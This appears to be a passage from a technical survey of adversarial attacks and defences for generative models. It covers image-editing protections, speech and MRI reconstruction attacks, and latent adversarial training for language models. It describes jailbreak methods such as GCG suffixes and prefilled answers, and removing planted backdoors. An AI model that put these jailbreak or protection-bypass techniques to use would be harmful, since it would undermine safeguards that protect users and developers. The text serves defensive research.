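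The distance between a generated image and a reference image can't settle whether the model is a copy of the reference under copyright law. Some legal scholars argue that a model is a copy of an image if someone can reconstruct a near-exact version from it. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues instead that successful reconstruction does not necessarily show that the model contains a copy in the legal sense.

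### A procedure for testing a suspected copy

1. Align the images. Stable Diffusion's training takes random square crops of photographs that aren't square, so the evaluator has to try every position of the crop. If the developer also flipped images during training, the evaluator should try mirror images too.
2. Bring both images to the same size and to pixel values from 0 to 1, and report the RMS distance together with the resolution. Shrinking removes fine detail, so two images can be closer at 32 pixels than at 512.
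3. Choose a distance that suits the suspected kind of copying, and check that the references are the right ones. RMS distance, over the whole image and over tiles, suits near-exact copies, and an embedding suits rearranged ones. Majhi and Bagchi found that Stable Diffusion 2 copies layouts that many training images share. When they compared outputs only with the image matching each caption, they found no memorised images, although 1,184 of 1,576 outputs copied some image on their list.
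4. Calibrate on unrelated images. Generate the same number of outputs for each control, with the same settings, and rank the suspect among them. Too few controls make the test weak. With 61 controls, no p-value can be below 1/62, and for 61 suspects the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure then accepts none unless at least 20 of them score that low.
5. Inspect pairs by eye on both sides of the threshold, and repeat the count at several thresholds, as Kriplani and colleagues advise. State what any percentage is a share of. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025), which deals with brain scans, reports the share of training images that have at least one duplicate among the outputs. The 109 images from Stable Diffusion are one for every 3,200 captions, but only one for every 1.6 million outputs.

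## What changes when the attacked model outputs an image or a sound?

A classifier returns a label, so an attack either changes the label or doesn't. A model that edits photographs or cleans up recordings returns thousands of numbers, and almost any change to the input alters them slightly. *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI* (2022) points out that an attack on such a model needs a measure of severity. We then have to track both how far the input may change and how far the output ends up from a reference.

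An attacker can push the output of a model f away from its original value:

maximise ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Or the attacker can pull it towards a chosen target t:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − t‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit applies only to the input, and its norm doesn't have to match the one used for the output.

Suppose a model produces two outputs by multiplying its first input by 10 and its second by 0.5. Within an l2 radius of 0.1, an attacker can move the first output by 1 by changing only the first input. If the target requires the second output to move by 1, the attacker can move it by only 0.05. So an attacker who only wants to damage the output can use whichever direction the model amplifies most, but that direction may not help an attacker who needs a specific output.

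A targeted search can start from the original input, but a search that pushes the output away from the original needs a random start. At δ = 0 the output hasn't moved, so the distance being maximised is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The random start isn't needed if the model's own randomness already makes the output differ from the original.

### PhotoGuard

In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023), Salman, Khaddaj, Mądry and colleagues used the targeted form to protect photographs. Their software, PhotoGuard, uses ordinary PGD with a new objective to perturb a picture before its owner posts it online. If a forger later edits the picture with Stable Diffusion, the result should look unrealistic.

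Stable Diffusion first uses an encoder, E, to compress a picture into a shorter list of numbers called a latent. A diffusion process then changes the latent to fit a text prompt, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. The simpler version of PhotoGuard attacks only the encoder:

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − z_target‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

The target z_target can be the latent of a plain grey picture. PGD takes 200 sign steps of 2/255. If this succeeds, the rest of the model receives something close to that latent, but it still follows the prompt. In one example, the forger wanted to turn a photograph of two men at a tennis match into a wedding picture. The model still drew two men in wedding suits, though with visible flaws.

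The second version replaces the encoder with the whole editing process, f, and uses a target image instead of a target latent:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − x_target‖₂² subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 16/255

Since f includes the prompt, this search can suppress the prompt's effect too, and no wedding suits appeared. But it needs far more memory. Backpropagation normally stores intermediate values from every denoising step, and Salman and colleagues used 100 steps for each edit. A graphics processor with 40 GB of memory couldn't hold all those values, so they computed the gradient through only a few steps. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023) gives the number as four. The search therefore attacks a shortened process and relies on the perturbation also working on the full one.

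### Why a large output distance isn't protection

Salman and colleagues made 60 edits, compared each edit of a protected photograph with the same edit of the original, and reported the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 1, the RMS distance is 10 to the power −PSNR/20, which gives the approximate values below.

| Added to the photograph | PSNR against the unprotected edit | RMS distance | Grey levels |
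|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 19.2 dB | 0.11 | 28 |
| Encoder version | 14.9 dB | 0.18 | 46 |
| Diffusion version | 13.6 dB | 0.21 | 53 |

The perturbations change the photograph by at most 16 grey levels, so the diffusion version moved the output more than three times as far as the input. Random noise moved the output by 28 levels, a distance of 0.11, although Salman and colleagues describe the resulting edits as almost identical to the unprotected ones. Distances of 0.18 and 0.21 should therefore be compared with 0.11 rather than with zero.

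Each photograph and its protected copy were edited with the same random seed, chosen because it gave a realistic edit of the original. Using the same seed isolates the effect of the perturbation, but choosing it on the original favours the protection, because a forger could also try many seeds on the protected copy.

The larger problem is that the unprotected edit is only one of many pictures that would satisfy the forger. *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a portrait edited with the prompt "make her a witch". Without protection, the editor added heavy witch make-up. When the portrait was protected with PhotoGuard's diffusion version or with another method, the edits were at RMS distances of about 0.19 and 0.09, respectively, from the unprotected edit. Both still showed a witch, with features such as a pointed hat instead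 of the make-up.

Dong and colleagues count an edit as blocked only if it fails to follow the prompt or looks badly damaged. Two Gemini models judge each picture and must agree. In a check on 150 samples, the models agreed with people 74% of the time, and people agreed with one another 76% of the time.

With Stable Diffusion 3 and a perturbation limit of 0.03, PhotoGuard's encoder version blocked 63% of edits made with the original prompts and 54% of those made with new prompts, although the edits with new prompts were farther from their unprotected counterparts (0.16 compared with 0.12). The encoder version doesn't use the prompt, so the drop in blocked edits must come from the prompts themselves or from chance. The diffusion version, which does use the prompt, fell from 67% to 48%. Editors also fail on some prompts without any protection, and Dong and colleagues' tables don't include that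 failure rate, so these percentages probably overstate what the perturbations achieve.

Tang, Ayambem and colleagues (2025) report in *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* that protection may even help the forger. They edited the Flickr8k collection of about 8,000 photographs with and without PhotoGuard, using five random seeds. Between 54% and 68% of the protected photographs, depending on the prompt and the measure, gave edits that matched the prompt at least as well as the unprotected ones. For changes of artistic style, the figures were 68% to 78% with PhotoGuard and 54% to 57% with Mist and Glaze, two tools for protecting artworks. They argue that the diffusion process treats the perturbation as noise and replaces it with new content that follows the prompt.

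Salman and colleagues had found the opposite with the diffusion version, whose edits matched their prompts less well. Their 60 edits kept part of each photograph fixed, whereas Tang and colleagues let the model redraw the whole picture. A better match to the prompt also isn't necessarily a failure of protection. One prompt asked for two cats on a couch, starting from a photograph of a girl entering a cabin. An edit could match that prompt better because less of the girl remained, which is a result that someone protecting her photograph would want.

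### Compression and purification

JPEG compression can remove PhotoGuard's protection. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues saved protected pictures as JPEG files and could then edit them successfully. In their examples, the encoder version of PhotoGuard stopped working between JPEG quality settings of 95 and 85, and the diffusion version between 85 and 75. Blurring, rotating and flipping the pictures did not remove the protection. The evidence is a few pictures rather than a success rate, but JPEG compression is so common that a forger might remove the protection by accident.

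An owner can include compression in the search for a perturbation, as Salman and colleagues suggest for transformations in general. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reply that the forger has the advantage of acting second. Unlike an attack on a finished classifier, a protective perturbation is fixed in advance and has to withstand every method invented while the picture stays online. They add that people can still recognise the protected picture, so some way of recovering its content must exist.

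*BlurGuard* (2025) describes several purification methods, which try to remove the protective perturbation from a picture. Two of them, DiffPure and PDM-Pure, add a little noise to the picture and then use a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. *DiffusionGuard* (2024) reports that its perturbations survive JPEG compression, cropping and other cleaning better than earlier ones.

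Salman and colleagues propose cooperating with developers to protect images from future editing models. A developer could train each new model to respond to existing protective perturbations, so that old pictures stay protected. This would work only for developers who agreed to take part.

### Protection against editors the owner can't inspect

PGD needs the gradients of the editing model, but an image's owner doesn't know which model a forger will use. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much protection PhotoGuard's diffusion version loses when the forger uses a different model. Perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 3 moved that model's edits by an RMS distance of 0.12. Perturbations made on another editor, InstructPix2Pix, moved Stable Diffusion 3's edits by only 0.08.

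The TDAE method raised this to 0.09. It penalises the length of the loss gradient so that the protection depends less on the exact model. Every few steps, it also searches for a small change to the encoded prompt that would make the edit work again, then adjusts the perturbation to block that change too.

Other recent work tries to make protection more general or reduce the computation it needs. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) trains one perturbation that an owner can add to any picture. *SPIN* (2026) avoids running the whole diffusion process by estimating the finished latent from an intermediate step. It also averages over random variations so that the result depends less on any one prompt or seed.

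These defenses may not work against commercial editors, whose gradients are secret. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 148 pictures on GPT-Image-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Image and Grok Imagine. The two versions of PhotoGuard, with perturbations made on an open editor, blocked 2.0% to 12.8% of edits, and TDAE blocked 7.4% to 14.2%.

MIRAGE attacks the moderation system that screens pictures before editing, rather than the editor itself. It uses PGD, within an l-infinity limit of 16/255, to alter a photograph so that it resembles sexually explicit material to eight open models. The altered photograph is meant to cause the same mistake in a commercial filter, which would then refuse the request whatever the prompt. This worked for 100% of the pictures on GPT-Image, 88.5% on Gemini and 94.0% on Grok. The problem is again an attack on a classifier, and because a refusal is easy to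 recognise, there is no need to judge the distance between outputs.

The table shows refusal rates for 48 photographs of people after a forger tries to remove the protection.

| What the forger does first | GPT-Image | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Saves as a JPEG at quality 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Crops and sharpens, as for a social media preview | 73.0% | 77.0% | 75.0% |
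| Cleans the picture with an open diffusion editor | 56.2% | 64.6% | 78.0% |
| Runs PGD against the protection, using four open models | 8.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

MIRAGE therefore stops casual forgers much better than determined ones. The last method damages some pictures, though. If edits in which the person no longer looked the same also count as blocked, the blocked share rises to 47.9% on GPT-Image, but only to 14.6% on Gemini and 12.5% on Grok. A forger can also avoid moderation altogether by running an open editor. Nasery and colleagues suggest adding PhotoGuard's objective to prevent this, but they show only a few examples.

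The protection also has drawbacks for the owner. A limit of 16/255 can leave visible marks, but lowering it to 4/255 reduced the refusal rates to between 17% and 50%. Services with similar filters might also reject the owner's harmless photograph. Providers can change their filters without notice, and Nasery and colleagues suspected this had happened when their results on Grok shifted during June 2026.

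### Putting words into a recording

Speech enhancement software removes background noise from recordings and telephone calls. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025), in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, looked for perturbations that would turn the enhanced speech into a different sentence. They worked with spectrograms, which divide a sound into short time intervals and narrow frequency bands. The attack uses PGD to minimise the squared l2 distance between the enhanced output and a clean recording of the attacker's sentence, while keeping the perturbed input inside an l2 ball around the original noisy input.

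An l2 limit controls the perturbation's total energy but not how audible it is. People hardly hear a quiet sound when a louder one masks it at a similar pitch and time. Makarov and colleagues therefore estimate a hearing threshold for every cell of the spectrogram. They compare it with the perturbation's current level, convert the remaining headroom into a weight between 0 and 1, and multiply the gradient by it:

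δ ← Π(δ − η · weight ⊙ gradient)

Here η is the step size and Π is the usual l2 projection. The perturbation grows mainly where the recording masks it. A tolerance in decibels sets how far the perturbation may exceed the estimated threshold.

They tested 100 random pairs of recordings, taking 150 steps for each. Five versions of a speech recogniser transcribed the outputs. The word error rate counts mistakes relative to the attacker's sentence, so a low rate means the attack succeeded. It can exceed 1 because extra words count as mistakes. These are the results for a network that maps noisy speech directly to clean speech, with a tolerance of 20 dB.

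| l2 radius | Word error rate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Perturbation's l2 length as a share of the recording's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.17 | 32.5 dB | 2% |
| 6 | 0.45 | 21.2 dB | 9% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 12.9 dB | 23% |
| 15 | 0.17 | 5.6 dB | 52% |

At a radius of 10, the output contained about one mistake for every five words of the attacker's sentence, though results varied widely between pairs. The perturbation was about as loud as the background noise in many of the original recordings. Without the tolerance, the perturbation had to stay below the estimated hearing threshold, and the attack failed, with 1.37 mistakes per word at the same radius. Makarov and colleagues judged audibility with automatic measures rather than listeners, so their results don't show that the successful attacks would go unnoticed.

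A diffusion-based enhancer was harder to control, with an error rate of 0.80 at the same radius and tolerance. The attack computed gradients through all 25 denoising steps by discarding intermediate values and recalculating them when needed. This takes about twice the computation but keeps memory almost constant, so the attack avoids the shortcut that PhotoGuard used.

Part of the diffusion model's resistance came from randomness. With no limits on the perturbation, fixing the model's random noise reduced the error rate from 0.47 to 0.27. Averaging gradients over many random draws, the standard way to attack defences that rely on randomness, might make the attack stronger.

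### False details in medical scans

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner measures spatial frequencies rather than pixels. Measuring all of them can take hours, so hospitals usually measure only some, and software reconstructs the picture from the incomplete data. Nobody looks at the raw measurements, so asking whether a perturbation of them is visible makes little sense. *Localized adversarial artifacts for compressed sensing MRI* instead calls a perturbation imperceptible if its l2 norm is small compared with the scanner's normal measurement noise.

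*On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) showed that barely visible perturbations could create misleading features in the output of several neural networks. For one network, the strongest perturbation produced an image that a clinician could dismiss as physically impossible, so the perturbation that changes the output most is not always the most dangerous.

Researchers still disagree about whether neural networks are more sensitive to perturbations than older reconstruction methods. *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021) used perturbations with a fixed l2 norm and found that both trained networks and untrained methods were sensitive. *On Instabilities of Conventional Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction to Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) found large instabilities in conventional methods too. A review, *Deep Learning for Accelerated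 and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), found no conclusive evidence that neural networks were more sensitive.

Most of these attacks just increase the reconstruction error, the objective that *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (2023) writes as a maximum over an l-infinity ball. Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to insert a specific false detail, a short white line in the middle of the scan. Let F be the reconstruction network, z the measurements, t the original reconstruction with the line drawn on it, and m a mask that is 1 on the line and 0 elsewhere. They minimised

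‖m ⊙ (F(z + δ) − t)‖₂² / |m| + ‖(1 − m) ⊙ (F(z + δ) − F(z))‖₂² / |1 − m|

where |m| and |1 − m| are the numbers of pixels inside and outside the mask. The first term pulls the line towards the target, and the second keeps everything else in place. The search took 150 steps within an l-infinity radius of 10⁻⁶, on the scanner's own numerical scale.

The table compares the change in the network's output with the change in a simple reconstruction, which only applies an inverse Fourier transform to the measurements. UNet and VarNet are two standard networks.

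| Network and scans | PSNR, simple reconstruction | PSNR, network output | Growth in RMS distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, single-coil knee | 55.6 dB | 34.2 dB | 12 times |
| UNet, multi-coil knee | 50.4 dB | 28.5 dB | 12 times |
| UNet, multi-coil brain | 61.7 dB | 26.0 dB | 61 times |
| VarNet, multi-coil knee | 50.7 dB | 31.7 dB | 9 times |
| VarNet, multi-coil brain | 60.1 dB | 41.7 dB | 8 times |

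The networks amplified the perturbations, but the result was not always just a false line. For UNet's brain scans, the average SSIM between the original and attacked outputs was only 0.68. A short line affects few of the local comparisons that make up SSIM, so the attack must often have damaged much of the scan. VarNet's brain scans averaged 0.98, which is more consistent with adding only a line.

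Buğday and colleagues infer that ordinary noise could easily cause such errors in practice. Their experiments don't test this, because PGD computed every perturbation and random noise would be very unlikely to point in the same direction. They suggest using the attack to train more reliable networks, or to produce examples for a detector.

They also tried to detect the false details with PSNR, SSIM and a normalised RMS error, but the values for reliable and altered reconstructions overlapped almost completely. A global distance is poorly suited to this task because it can be smaller for a false detail than for a harmless change. In a scan of 320 by 320 pixels, a false spot of 5 by 5 pixels at half of full brightness gives an RMS distance of 0.008, while brightening the whole scan by 1% of full brightness gives 0.01.

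## What happens when the ball is placed inside a network?

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can't change a word slightly, the way they can brighten a pixel by a hundredth. The model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, and PGD can compute a gradient for that vector. But a small step along the gradient would almost always end at a vector that doesn't match any token, so no text could produce it.

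Attackers therefore search for whole tokens. The best-known method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens to a prompt and improves it one token at a time. In each round, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements, runs the model on a sample of them and keeps the one that raises the loss most. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran the model on 128 candidates in every round. Adversarial training on such attacks repeats this search throughout, which takes a great deal of computation.

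Latent adversarial training (LAT) places the ball around activations inside the network rather than around the input. Each layer of a language model adds to every token's vector, and LAT perturbs the values of these vectors between layers, which are called activations. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, with 4,096 activations per token after each one. Activations vary continuously, so PGD works on them as it does on pixels.

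### The training procedure

Let f be the part of the network up to a chosen layer and g the part after it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

min over θ of Σ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

This is the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, except that δ is added to f(x) rather than x. In practice, training usually also includes a term that preserves ordinary ability:

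1. Choose the layers. Casper and colleagues perturb one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, usually got better results from four evenly spaced layers, each with its own ball.
2. Run a prompt through the network to get its activations at those layers.
3. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on δ inside the l2 ball.
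4. Hold δ fixed and update the weights so that the network behaves well despite the perturbation.
5. Train on ordinary text without any perturbation, so that the model stays useful. The developer can train the model to give good answers to harmless requests, or penalise the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the original model.
6. Repeat with the next batch.

Without step 5, a model could satisfy step 4 by refusing every request.

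As with attacks on classifiers, δ can be untargeted, raising the loss on the correct answer y, or targeted, making a particular bad answer more likely. If the correct answer is a refusal, an untargeted attack can succeed by making the model produce gibberish, whereas a targeted attack has to make it comply.

### Untargeted training

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that the developer has no examples of. They planted backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger, in each model. They then trained the model further on clean data with latent adversarial training (LAT), ordinary adversarial training or random perturbations of the activations. For the language models, "ordinary" adversarial training perturbed the embeddings.

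The image model was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and the tests included 18 kinds of attack that no method had used in training. Casper and colleagues ran each method at several radii and plotted clean accuracy against robust accuracy. LAT gave the best trade-offs throughout. It improved the area under the trade-off curve by 68% more than adversarial training did, both for the new attacks and for backdoors triggered by a patch in the image. For backdoors triggered by natural features, the advantage was only 1.5%. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the model more vulnerable to the new attacks.

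The advantage was much smaller for a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, at 1.1% for attacks written by people and 1.0% for backdoors. In Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed eight backdoors better than adversarial training when the second stage used one collection of conversations, but worse when it used another. All three methods made the backdoors stronger in some runs.

Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose one for its high clean and robust performance. Adversarial training on inputs involves no choice of layer, so the comparison somewhat favours LAT.

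### Targeted training

Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted training against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. Each training example has a harmful request, a harmful answer r and a refusal c. The attacker changes only the activations of the request's tokens, and minimises

−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c))

where P is the probability of an answer under the perturbation. The weight update then minimises the same expression with r and c exchanged, plus the term for ordinary ability.

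The table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded against Llama-3-8B-instruct. "Refusal training" uses the same pairs of answers without perturbations. The last column gives the results when training adds perturbations to both the embeddings and the deeper activations.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
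| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, while refusal training alone left it unchanged. Untargeted training hurt general performance less but was much weaker against GCG and against attackers who write the start of the answer.

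The last column doesn't show how much the deeper layers contributed. On Llama-2-7B-chat, where Sheshadri and colleagues tested embedding perturbations separately, those perturbations had already reduced every attack's success rate to 4.3% or less, so the deeper ones could add little. An automatic grader counted the successes, and Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of them were false alarms. They also jailbroke the Llama-3 model by hand, with a question posed as history homework.

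The backdoor experiments isolate the effect of LAT more clearly. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models that gave harmful answers after a secret trigger, and tried to remove this behaviour without knowing the trigger. A reward model gave safer answers higher scores. After ordinary preference training, four of the models scored between −8.7 and −1.3 when the trigger was present. With LAT, they scored between 0.0 and 2.8. MMLU scores usually fell by less than one percentage point.

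LAT was less successful at removing knowledge. Zephyr-7B correctly answered 62.5% of questions on hazardous biology, compared with 25% for guessing. An unlearning method reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%. But after up to 20 rounds of retraining on the same two examples, the model without LAT scored 63.0% and the model with LAT scored 55.4%. Most of the knowledge was evidently still in the network, or at least very easy to restore.

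In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) use the method to keep a model from repeating private details from a document. The perturbation pushes the model to reveal them, and training suppresses that response while a KL penalty preserves the model's other abilities. Because an attacker could still get the model to paraphrase the details, they add a second model to check each output and a third to rewrite it if necessary.

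### Why activation radii are hard to compare

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with LAT as a baseline for their defence. The table compares their settings with those of He and colleagues.

| Study | Model | Perturbed layers | l2 radius | PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assogba and colleagues | Four models, 2 to 9 billion parameters | Embedding, 8, 16 and 24 | 6.0 | 16 |
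| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 1.0 | 8 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-3B | 8 | 1.5 | 8 |
| He and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |

A radius of 6.0 doesn't necessarily allow a stronger attack than a radius of 0.5, because activations, unlike pixels, have no fixed scale from 0 to 1. A perturbation of length 1 changes a token's vector by 10% if the vector typically has a length of 10, but by 1% if the typical length is 100.

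The scale can even change without affecting the model's output. Llama models rescale each token's vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. If we doubled the embeddings and everything the layers add to them, the model would give the same answers, but a perturbation of length 6 would have half its former effect.

The layer matters because the vectors usually get longer as they pass through the network. Heimersheim and Turner reported in 2023 that vector length in GPT-2 XL grows by about 4.5% per layer, which amounts to a factor of about eight over the model's 48 layers. A perturbation added at a later layer also passes through fewer remaining layers, so even perturbations of the same relative size can have different effects at different layers.

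The size of the perturbation also depends on how many tokens are perturbed. He and colleagues perturb the last 20 tokens. If a radius of 1 applies to all 20 together and the perturbation is spread evenly, each token's vector moves by 1/√20, or about 0.22. If the radius applies to each token separately, every vector can move by 1, and the combined perturbation can reach a length of about 4.5. To make a radius interpretable, a study would need to report the typical length of the activations at each layer, the number of perturbed tokens, and whether the radius applies to each token or to all of them together.

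How far a search can move depends on the step size as well as the number of steps. He and colleagues start from a random point and take eight steps of ε/5, a total of 1.6ε, so the search can't cross the whole ball. Assogba and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.001, but the length of each step also depends on the update rule. If each step moved every value by 0.001, 16 steps could move a vector of 4,096 values by only about 1.0. A radius of 6 per token would then have no effect, much like the radius of 60 in the horse and zebra experiments.

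The ball's shape is also questionable. Sheshadri and colleagues call it "arguably unnatural" for activations, which vary much more in some directions than in others. In one unlearning experiment, they rescaled the directions so that variation was equal before applying the limit. Unlearning was weaker and general ability suffered less, but they had also changed which weights they trained, so the rescaling may not be the cause. Casper and colleagues found no clear difference between ordinary l2 distance and a version scaled for each neuron.

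### Rewording and cost

A model should answer a question equally well however the user phrases it. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, tested whether latent perturbations help with this, using 100 questions with ten rewordings each. They measured how often another model rated the tested model's answer above GPT-4's, taking the worst result across the rewordings of each question.

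They also proposed a variant that swaps the objective and the constraint. It makes δ as long as possible while keeping the loss within a small margin of its original value, instead of raising the loss within a fixed radius. The idea is that a rewording may move the activations a long way without changing the meaning.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, worst | Llama-3-8B, average | Mistral-7B, worst | Mistral-7B, average |
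|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 15.39% | 0.01% | 12.62% |
| LAT | 2.04% | 14.98% | 1.38% | 12.06% |
| Fu and Barez's variant | 1.99% | 15.48% | 1.59% | 14.05% |

The worst-case gains are tiny. LAT improved Llama-3-8B's score by less than one question in 100, and a simpler method that trains the model to answer rewordings consistently reached 3.09%. In a second table, Fu and Barez give their variant a worst-case score of 4.98% on the same model, which differs from its score in the first table by more than any of the gains on that model. LAT also lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a test of easy science questions from 80.3% to 62.8%.

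The evidence that LAT saves computation is much stronger. The standard comparison is R2D2, which trains on GCG attacks. Sheshadri and colleagues report that their method needed over 700 times fewer passes through Llama-2-7B-chat than R2D2, and about 36 times fewer GPU hours. LAT saved less compared with the version of R2D2 that He and colleagues used. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then attacked it with GCG.

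| Training | GCG success | Trillions of operations per training step |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97% | |
| R2D2 | 58% | 3,750 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 8% | 185 |
| LAT | 2% | 167 |
| He and colleagues' cheaper LAT | 15% | 140 |

The eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the computation in LAT, according to an estimate by He and colleagues. To reduce this, they run PGD on a copy of the model with a quarter of the neurons removed from its feed-forward blocks. They also freeze the original weights and train only a small correction to the activations. Across three models, these changes reduced computation by an average of 29.6%, with some loss of robustness.

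As with images, the defence depends on a good inner search. On Pythia-1.4B, GCG succeeded 26% of the time when PGD ran on the full model, 33% when it ran on a copy lacking a quarter of those neurons, and 89% when the copy lacked half. The GCG attacks ran for only ten rounds, so longer attacks might succeed more often against all the defences.

### Does the ball contain anything real?

The main objection to LAT is that a perturbed activation may not correspond to any input. The ball contains infinitely many points, but a model with a fixed vocabulary and limited prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts. Training may therefore waste effort and reduce some of the network's ordinary ability by preparing it for states it will never be in.

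Casper and colleagues accept the premise and treat it as an advantage. A developer can't list every future jailbreak or backdoor trigger, but many of them may lead to similar activations. If the ball covers those activations, training can prevent the failure before anyone has found an input that causes it.

This reply works only if the ball contains the activations that cause real failures. The backdoor results support this assumption, because LAT removed most of the harmful behaviour without using the triggers. But Sheshadri and colleagues knew roughly what that behaviour looked like and trained on similar harmful text. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that LAT works when the cause of a failure is unknown than when the kind of failure is unknown. Casper and colleagues assumed less in their untargeted experiments, and their results were less consistent.

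He et al. found a clear case where the reply fails. Their PasswordMatch task has inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, and GCG adds ten more. GCG succeeded against 92% of inputs on the undefended Pythia-1.4B, 88% after LAT and 4% after R2D2. They conclude that LAT transfers poorly to added text about as long as the prompt. Such text probably moves the activations well outside the ball. On a spam-detection task with longer inputs, LAT reduced GCG's success rate from 96% to 29%, but R2D2 reduced it to 11%.

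The loss of ordinary ability also varies. Assogba and colleagues found that LAT made three of their four models safer than their own defence did at its strongest setting. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods made the model about equally safe, but LAT left it markedly less useful.

LAT therefore makes many failures less likely with relatively little compute, but robustness within the activation ball doesn't guarantee robustness to inputs whose activations fall outside it. A more direct test would measure how far real jailbreaks move the activations and compare those distances with the radius. Fu and Barez did something similar for rewordings. In one layer of Llama-2-13B-chat, the rewording with the worst answer tended to be farther from the original question than rewordings were from one another. The correlation between this distance and the loss of quality was only 0.36, so l2 distance between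 activations only weakly predicts which inputs cause problems.

### A ball around the weights

We can also centre the ball on the network's weights, w:

min over w of max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of L(w + δ)

Here L is the ordinary training loss and ρ is the radius. Foret and colleagues introduced this method in 2020 as sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). The aim is to find weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, not to defend against an attacker who changes the weights. The hope is that the network will then do better on new data.

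Suppose a network has a single weight and its loss has two valleys. At a distance d from the bottom, the loss is 50d² in the first valley and 0.1 + 0.5d² in the second. Ordinary training favors the bottom of the first valley, where the loss is 0 rather than 0.1. But within ρ = 0.1 of the bottom, the worst loss is 0.5 in the first valley and 0.105 in the second, so SAM favors the second, flatter valley.

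To solve the inner problem in one step, let g be the gradient of L at w. For a small δ,

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + g·δ

As in an l2 attack on an image, the best δ points along g and has the full length allowed:

δ* = ρ · g / ‖g‖₂

This is a single normalised PGD step of length ρ from the centre. It ends on the edge of the ball, so it needs no projection.

SAM then computes a second gradient at w + δ*, returns to w and uses that gradient for the update:

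w ← w − η · ∇L(w + δ*)

where η is the learning rate. Like adversarial training, this treats δ* as a constant. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation.

Foret and colleagues reported that SAM improved accuracy on several image datasets and made models more resistant to wrong labels in the training data. Wu and colleagues combined the two kinds of ball in 2020 by perturbing the images and the weights at the same time, which reduced robust overfitting. Fan and colleagues applied SAM to unlearning in 2025, since retraining a model to recover removed knowledge also changes its weights. They found that SAM made the knowledge harder to recover.

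Researchers agree that SAM often improves accuracy but disagree about why. The original explanation is that flat regions of the loss generalise better, but Dinh and colleagues had already found a problem with this idea in 2017. In a network that computes w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), the weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. But a perturbation of length 0.05 can change the second weight by 5% in the first case and by 50% in the second. The two networks can therefore differ in sharpness while making identical predictions. Later versions of SAM avoid this by scaling the ball to the size of the weights.

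In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues compared many modern networks using measures of sharpness that rescale the ball to correct for the scale of the weights. These measures predicted accuracy on new data poorly, and in some cases the sharper networks did better.

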